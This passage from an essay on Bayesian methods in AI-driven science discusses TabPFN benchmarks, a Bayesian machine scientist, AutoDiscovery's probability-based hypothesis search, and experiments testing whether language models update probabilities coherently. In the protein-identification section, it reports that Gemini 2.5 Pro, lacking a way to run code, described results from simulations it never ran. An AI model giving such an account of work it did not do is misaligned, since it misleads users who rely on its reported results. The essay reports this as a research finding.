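| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 | 0.885 |
| MIMIC | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| eICU | 0.759 | 0.792 |

TabPFN won twice and lost twice, but only the losses were larger than the variation between repeated runs. Another 2026 study, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, seems from its title to have reached a similar conclusion.

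Prior Labs has since released a stronger version of TabPFN. *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) ranks it first among 89 methods on a standard collection of tables, where its strongest variant won 96 per cent of comparisons with the best conventional method. On a harder collection it also came first overall, but tuned conventional neural networks still led on very large tables and on tables whose test cases came from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matched these networks on test cases from later periods and new groups.

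An approximate Bayesian method has beaten tuned tree-based models on many small and medium-sized tables, where one would expect a good prior to matter most. The prior is a program that generates artificial tables, not anyone's opinion about diabetes or loans. Prior Labs tuned it towards wide and grouped data after earlier versions had done badly on it. Engineers improved the prior by checking its predictions on many real tables, just as users of ridge regression choose a penalty by cross-validation.

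A prior that suits most tables can still mislead on a particular one. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) warns that the network's behaviour depends on how well the simulator matches the task. The danger is greater for estimates of a treatment's effect. If sicker patients are more likely to receive a drug, the drug will look worse than it is unless the analyst adjusts for their illness. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) shows that a mismatch between the built-in prior and the real process can distort this adjustment. The user may not notice, because the prior exists only as millions of simulated tables and the weights trained on them.

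### Programs that look for laws

In 2020 Roger Guimerà, Marta Sales-Pardo and colleagues built a program they called a Bayesian machine scientist, which searches for scientific laws in the form of formulas that fit a set of measurements. It gives each formula a prior probability and uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to find the probable ones.

The program approximates a formula's average likelihood by taking its maximum likelihood and dividing by the square root of the number of measurements, once for each adjustable parameter. This penalty is a version of the Occam factor. With 100 measurements, an extra parameter must raise the maximum likelihood tenfold to offset it. The formula's prior came from about 4,000 published equations that the researchers collected from Wikipedia. If scientists often add and multiply but rarely take the cosine of a cosine, a formula that does so gets a lower prior.

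Aristotle's penalty of 20 bits for Galileo's theory was his own judgement, whereas the program's penalty is based on a record of what earlier scientists found and chose to publish. It therefore reflects their habits as well as their successes. That record is a reasonable source for a prior, but it doesn't answer Glymour's worry that simple formulas tend to fail in the long run. In tests on artificial and real data, the program predicted new measurements more accurately than the other methods its designers tried. The same group later found that once measurements are noisy enough, no method can recover the true formula. When there was little noise, the Bayesian program could find the formula, while neural networks could only interpolate between the data points.

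In 2025, an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed that a neural network can predict the motion of planets without finding the law behind it. They trained the network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. They used a separate program to search for a formula that fit these force predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The formulas the program found looked nothing like Newton's law. They differed from one sample of solar systems to the next, and some did not include distance.

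This is good evidence that accurate forecasts do not require the right theory, as Ptolemy's astronomy had already shown, but weaker evidence for Bayesian methods. The machine scientist received the relevant quantities and a vocabulary of mathematical operations, while the orbit network had to work from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues also found that their formula-finding program recovered Newton's law without prior probabilities when they gave it answers based on the true forces and masses. The preference for short formulas may have been what helped, and one can state that preference as a prior or as a simple penalty.

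### Using surprise to choose experiments

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, used probabilities to decide what to test next. Their system, AutoDiscovery, gives a language model a dataset, and the model proposes a hypothesis and writes a program to test it. Before and after the test, the system queries the model many times on whether the hypothesis is true, and treats the proportion of "true" answers as a degree of belief. If the result moves this proportion across one half, the system counts it as a surprise and looks for more hypotheses in the same area.

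On 21 datasets, this search found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods. People with postgraduate degrees in science or related fields then judged some of the findings. They were surprised by 67 per cent of the findings selected by the change in the model's probabilities, compared with 11 to 21 per cent of those selected by asking the model to rate its own surprise or the finding's interest or usefulness. However, they found the results about equally interesting and useful whichever score had guided the search.

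Agarwal and colleagues argue that the system has to do the Bayesian arithmetic itself because the model does not. In their example, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rated the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan at 0.96 before they gave it any evidence. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answer dropped to 0.51, as if the prior had played no part. The system combined the two answers to get 0.74.

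The system's answer of 0.74 may not be the Bayesian one. The system pooled the two sets of answers with equal weight, which is close to averaging 0.96 and 0.51. Users can change the weight. If the later answers counted three times as much, the result would be about 0.62, and if they counted a third as much, about 0.85. Conditionalisation needs a likelihood ratio instead. If an even split of facts was equally probable whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.96. But if health really does predict lifespan, one would expect most of the facts to support the claim, so an even split counts against it. A ratio of 1 to 23 would lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.51, which matches the model's later answer. Nobody stated the ratio, so the example can't show which answer was right.

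A follow-up by Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, found a clearer departure from Bayesian practice in AutoDiscovery itself. The system had judged every hypothesis against the model's original opinions, ignoring what it had already discovered. When the researchers let the model see related earlier findings before giving its prior, the number of surprises fell by about 37 per cent. Human experts thought that at least a quarter of the supposed surprises they checked could have been predicted from earlier findings. When the researchers changed the search to avoid such predictable hypotheses and explore more widely, it found about 31 per cent more results that were still surprising given the earlier ones.

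The model predicted results best when it was given the 25 most similar earlier findings, and slightly worse when it was given all of them. A perfect Bayesian could never expect more evidence to make her predictions worse, since she would give irrelevant findings no weight, but leaving evidence out can help a real reasoner with limited attention.

### Whether language models revise probabilities correctly

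A Bayesian reasoner should not expect new evidence to raise or lower her probability on average, and researchers can test whether she follows this rule without knowing the right answer. The astronomer who gave a planet a probability of 0.2 had a 0.24 chance of seeing a dip, which would raise her probability to 0.667, and a 0.76 chance of seeing no dip, which would lower it to 0.053. The average of these two results, weighted by the chance of each, is her original 0.2. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which language models broke this rule on simple artificial data.

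In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first tested whether models were open to Dutch books. A model would be open to one if it gave a film a higher probability of scoring at least 95 per cent on a review site than of scoring at least 90. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, models usually gave incoherent answers in more than half of the 30 scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, one model was incoherent in 10 per cent of the scenarios and another in one.

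They then asked each model to identify a fictional protein as one of eight kinds by choosing among six experiments, and gave it the prior and the information needed to calculate the likelihoods. By the end, models that had to answer immediately gave the correct kind at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. When newer models could reason at length before answering, their posteriors were almost exact, and the best of them chose experiments as successfully as the Bayesian program.

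In a harder version, the likelihoods had no simple formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, correctly identified the need for simulation but, without a way to run code, reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could write and run code, it matched the Bayesian program on this version too.

Other tests gave less impressive results. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models judged the evidence in imaginary criminal trials. The larger models' probabilities agreed moderately well with Bayes' theorem, but they still made errors when instructed to follow it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' revisions agreed less and less with the theorem as a game went on. By contrast, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports nearly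 Bayesian answers from GPT-4o and Claude on a short psychology task. The test was easy, since most of the answers in one of its studies were 95 per cent or higher.

Forecasting real events is harder, because no one supplies the likelihoods. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a system that searches the web and estimates the probability of events such as election results. At each step, a language model updates a written record of its current probability and the main evidence on each side, without a fixed rule for revising them. On 400 questions, the system did better than the market prices and past frequencies it started from. Keeping the written record improved two models' forecasts by 3 and 2 points on a 100-point scale, but did not help a third model.

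Murphy also tried a more strictly Bayesian version, in which the language model estimated the likelihoods and the system applied the theorem to them. Its forecasts were less accurate than those the model revised on its own. Together with the protein experiment, this supports critics who say the hard part of scientific reasoning lies outside the theorem. Exact calculation set the standard for every model when the likelihoods were right, but made the forecasts worse when the likelihoods were guesses. This may be because multiplying many rough estimates compounds their errors, as in the debate about the origin of COVID-19.

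### What a benchmark can settle

In these experiments, explicit probability helped most when someone could supply a roughly correct prior and likelihoods. For TabPFN these came from simulation, which helped when real tables were small. In the protein experiment they were built into the setup, so the next test could be chosen by calculation. Explicit probability helped less, or did harm, when the test cases came from a new source or the likelihoods were guesses. These results can guide scientists in practice, but they do not settle whether scientific reasoning is Bayesian.

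A Bayesian can always explain why a Bayesian method lost to a data-driven one. If a program draws datasets from a prior, no method can have a better expected score on them, under a proper scoring rule, than exact Bayesian prediction with that prior. So when TabPFN loses to boosted trees on intensive-care patients, either the simulator that generated its training data is a poor match for hospital data or the network approximates the posterior badly. This is an instance of Duhem's problem, because the loss alone doesn't show which assumption failed. Wenzel and colleagues showed how to test this kind of explanation by checking whether the problem disappears when the assumptions are true.

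Wins for Bayesian methods are just as hard to interpret. TabPFN's success shows that its simulator has a useful inductive bias. Boosted trees have one too, although nobody has written it down as probabilities. A better simulator or a better way of growing trees could change which method performs better next year, but that would not be evidence for or against the claim that scientists reason in a Bayesian way.

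The benchmarks also score predictions and claims about data rather than belief in a theory. TabPFN gives a probability that a patient will recover, but not for any explanation of why. The orbit network would have scored almost perfectly on its forecasts without containing anything like Newton's law. AutoDiscovery does assign probabilities to hypotheses, but these are claims about a given dataset that a short program can check. No one can score the probability a method assigns to general relativity on the evidence available in 1915, because there is no agreed correct value to compare it with.
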